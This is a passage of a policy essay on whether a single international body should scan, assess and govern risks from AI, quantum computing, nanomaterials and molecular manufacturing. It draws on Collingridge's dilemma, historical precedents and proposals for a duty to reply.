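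A single forum would also be easier to block. Russia stopped the Wassenaar Arrangement from listing quantum computers, but that did not affect the OECD's work on nanomaterials. In a cross-field organisation that worked by consensus, a government in a dispute over AI could hold up work on both quantum computers and nanomaterials. Majority voting would remove the veto, but powerful states might then refuse to join.

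Warnings can also help people who want to cause harm. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to persuade colleagues not to publish related work. Bostrom explains that other scientists had little reason to keep quiet unless Szilard told them what worried him, which would spread the dangerous idea. A global body that announced an easy route to a weapon would have the same problem on a larger scale. Even if its staff read only public papers, their warnings would save an attacker the effort of finding the ones that mattered.

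The body could publish the existence of a danger and give the details only to people who could fix it, as AI companies did with the cryptographic weaknesses. But an organisation with nearly 200 member states would struggle to keep those details secret. According to one work in Hatz's review, Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. According to another, secrecy can damage the trust that cooperation needs.

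### One institution or many

Cihon and colleagues looked at trade, climate and other fields to see whether one institution or many should govern AI. They wrote only about AI, but most of their concerns would be greater for a body that covered several technologies.

A central institution can become very influential in its field. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with World Trade Organization rules. But large institutions are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. If a single institution fails, there may be no other to take over, and its failure can discredit better proposals that come later.

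There is also a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the American president could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew. A cross-field body would face the same trade-off with the leading states in every field it covered.

Governments could partly remedy some of these problems by giving the institution an expiry date, renegotiating its mandate on a fixed schedule, or starting with one subject and adding others. Supporters of a decentralised system reply that many institutions can try different approaches and learn from each other. But that system also favours the powerful, who have the resources to attend every forum and can move a dispute to whichever one suits them. The arguments about lobbying point both ways, since a single institution gives companies only one target to influence.

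Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, because governments might be stuck with it. For the time being, they recommended monitoring whether existing institutions contradicted each other, coordinated their work and filled gaps by themselves. Six years later, the main texts on AI rarely conflict, partly because so many are vague. The institutions have coordinated to some extent. For example, the Council of Europe's treaty borrowed the OECD's definition of AI. But they have not filled the gaps, most obviously in military AI beyond autonomous weapons.

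These gaps are a good reason for somebody to keep an overview, but a weaker reason for a central regulator. Powerful states wanted some of them, and Cihon and colleagues themselves suggest that the underlying problem may be geopolitical rather than structural. In *High vs. Low AGI*, the independent researcher Max (2025) also expects governance to stay fragmented, with cooperation on technical standards and secrecy in strategic projects.

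### Collingridge's dilemma

Any body that tried to act early would face the Collingridge dilemma. In *The social control of technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that society can easily change a technology while it is young, but does not yet know what needs changing. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What is your favorite deep, elegant, or beautiful explanation?*, 2012). His example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution it would cause.

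The record since 1980 is better than the dilemma suggests if it is read literally, as meaning that every control comes too early or too late. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology often carries an old kind of risk. For example, a regulator can know that a new engine's exhaust will contain familiar pollutants without understanding the engine in detail.

Nuclear power succeeded for a different reason. Its accidents are rare and hard to predict, but it has few sites, competent operators and several layers of protection. The Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal power stations caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010.

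According to the same article, control remains difficult when the cause of harm is new, when the risk depends on how people and governments respond, or when the technology is a broad capability without clear limits. Frontier AI fits the last two descriptions very closely, and molecular manufacturing probably would as well. Nanomaterials mostly pose a familiar problem of toxic exposure. A quantum attack on encryption is even easier to anticipate, because mathematicians can say in advance which methods it would break.

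Collingridge thought the goal should be decisions that people could reverse or correct once they knew more, rather than better prediction. *Governing the Rule Space* (Uricchio and Scagliola, 2026), an article on quantum regulation, starts from the similar idea that anticipation means building institutions that can respond, not forecasting exactly what will happen. Software that lets engineers swap one encryption method for another is a good example, since it helps no matter which method fails or when.

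### A body founded in 2000

ETC Group has claimed that the world might have saved billions of dollars and millions of lives if the UN had kept its earlier capacity to monitor technology. Nobody can verify that, but we can ask, more modestly, what a cross-field body founded in 2000 could have known and done.

A global body would have clearly seen the quantum threat to encryption. Peter Shor had published his method in 1994, and far fewer devices then depended on the encryption it would break. The body could not have predicted when a large enough machine would arrive, but it could have advised engineers to make encryption easy to replace and urged governments to fund research on alternatives. NIST opened its competition for replacements only in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. Collingridge's dilemma hardly applies here, because people could see the danger while change was still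 fairly cheap. Persuading anyone to pay for this work would have been harder, because the quantum computers of the time had only a handful of qubits.

For nanomaterials, a global body might have got testing started a few years earlier. Scientists already knew from asbestos that thin, durable fibres can cause cancer, which was reason enough to test long carbon nanotubes early, but the OECD did not start its programme until 2006. In the United States, though, there were soon too many initiatives. Marchant and Wallach describe federal agencies, university centres, a think-tank project and more than a dozen significant voluntary programmes, all working on the same questions with no one coordinating them. A coordinator might have achieved more than another group looking for risks.

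A global body listing future risks around 2000 would have put molecular manufacturing near the top. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned about it in a widely read magazine article in April of that year. The body would probably have expected the technology far too soon, and might have spent years on the threat of runaway self-replicating machines. If governments had spent heavily on a threat that did not arrive, they could have been less willing to listen to the next warning.

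AI is the hardest case. People had written for decades about machines more intelligent than humans, so the body could have named the general danger. But in 2000 it could hardly have known that the breakthrough of 2012 would come from neural networks trained on graphics cards made for video games, so an export control list written then to contain dangerous AI would have omitted those cards.

A permanent body, however, would have reassessed the risks every year, and by 2018 two G7 governments knew enough about AI to propose a panel. An international panel did not meet under the UN until more than seven years later. Most of the delay on AI came after governments had been warned, so a better forecast would not have helped much.

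This test makes the body look more useful than it would have been, because it includes only technologies that still matter today. A real list in 2000 would have included dozens of others, and monitoring them would also have cost money. Even so, foresight would have been useful where scientists already understood how the harm would occur and the remedy was worth having regardless.

### Whether agreement needs a crisis

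Wilkinson and colleagues think global rules on AI may have to wait for a crisis, and they base this view on three past emergencies. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter rules for banks. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but the attack led to little international governance. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, yet it left few international arrangements that would help with a similar threat.

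The financial crisis, unlike the pandemic, met four conditions:

- It harmed all the major economies at once.
- Experts broadly agreed on how it had spread.
- Institutions that could respond already existed.
- A few officials had enough accepted authority to act fast.

This account is persuasive about why rival states suddenly agree to restrict something they value, but less convincing as a general rule. Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, and NIST developed its new encryption standards without waiting for a disaster. One of Wilkinson and colleagues' own examples is also evidence against such a rule. American officials had a draft amendment on hydrofluorocarbons ready years before 2016, and countries adopted it when their interests aligned, without a sudden catastrophe.

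Some dangers would also never cause a crisis that prompts governments to act. A government that secretly broke its rivals' encryption, for example, would try hard to keep that hidden. With other dangers, the first clear evidence might be a disaster too large to recover from, so Bostrom wants some protections in place before the technology is invented.

Preparing beforehand is sound advice whichever view is right. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that states agree on the core duties of a draft treaty before an emergency and write the rest in separate parts, so that negotiators can choose the parts that fit the emergency. Enforcement should rely on existing bodies where possible. Early drafting would also give poorer countries a better chance to take part. They had little influence on the banking rules written after the 2008 financial crisis, because rich economies dominated the institutions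 that wrote them.

But deciding which emergencies to prepare for takes foresight. A draft treaty on AI failures in banking would be little help if someone used a molecular factory to make weapons. WannaCry also shows the limits of preparation. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that the attack exploited two months beforehand, but many organisations, including Britain's health service, had not installed it everywhere.

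### Scanning, assessing and deciding

A cross-field body looks more practical if it does not have to do everything. Of the three functions, scanning is the easiest to share, because the methods are much the same in every field and a team that reads about AI, chemistry and physics together is more likely to notice where they overlap. It would also be cheap, since even ten times the cost of supporting the UN's Scientific Advisory Board would be only about $7 million a year. The team should follow technologies that no regulator covers and publish how accurate its past forecasts were. None of this needs a treaty, and an existing body could take it on.

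Some of the work of assessing risks can be shared across fields. One office could provide staff, methods and rules for handling dangerous information, while separate groups of specialists assess each technology. ETC Group's scientific panel, with its working groups, would suit this arrangement well. The office could bring two groups together for a question that crosses fields.

Decisions should mostly stay with separate institutions, because regulating chemicals, controlling chip exports and inspecting weapons require different legal powers and different members. Keeping decisions separate also limits the damage when one institution fails. Neither this arrangement nor a single global body would settle the hardest political disputes.

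A duty to reply could connect the assessors with decision-makers. Suppose that in 2030 an AI system designs an error-correction method that cuts the number of qubits needed to break common encryption by 90%. The scanning team spots the result and asks cryptographers and quantum engineers to check it within three months. They confirm it and conclude that many countries plan to replace their encryption too late. The office sends this finding to the standards agencies, financial regulators and the UN's cyber security forum, and each must say publicly within six months what it will do.

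A regulator could still keep its old deadline, but it would have to explain why. Some governments might reject even this duty. The United States, for example, voted against appointing the members of a UN panel that is not allowed to make recommendations. The duty would probably have to start with agencies that volunteered for it, and the encryption authorities are good candidates because every country gains from protecting its own data.
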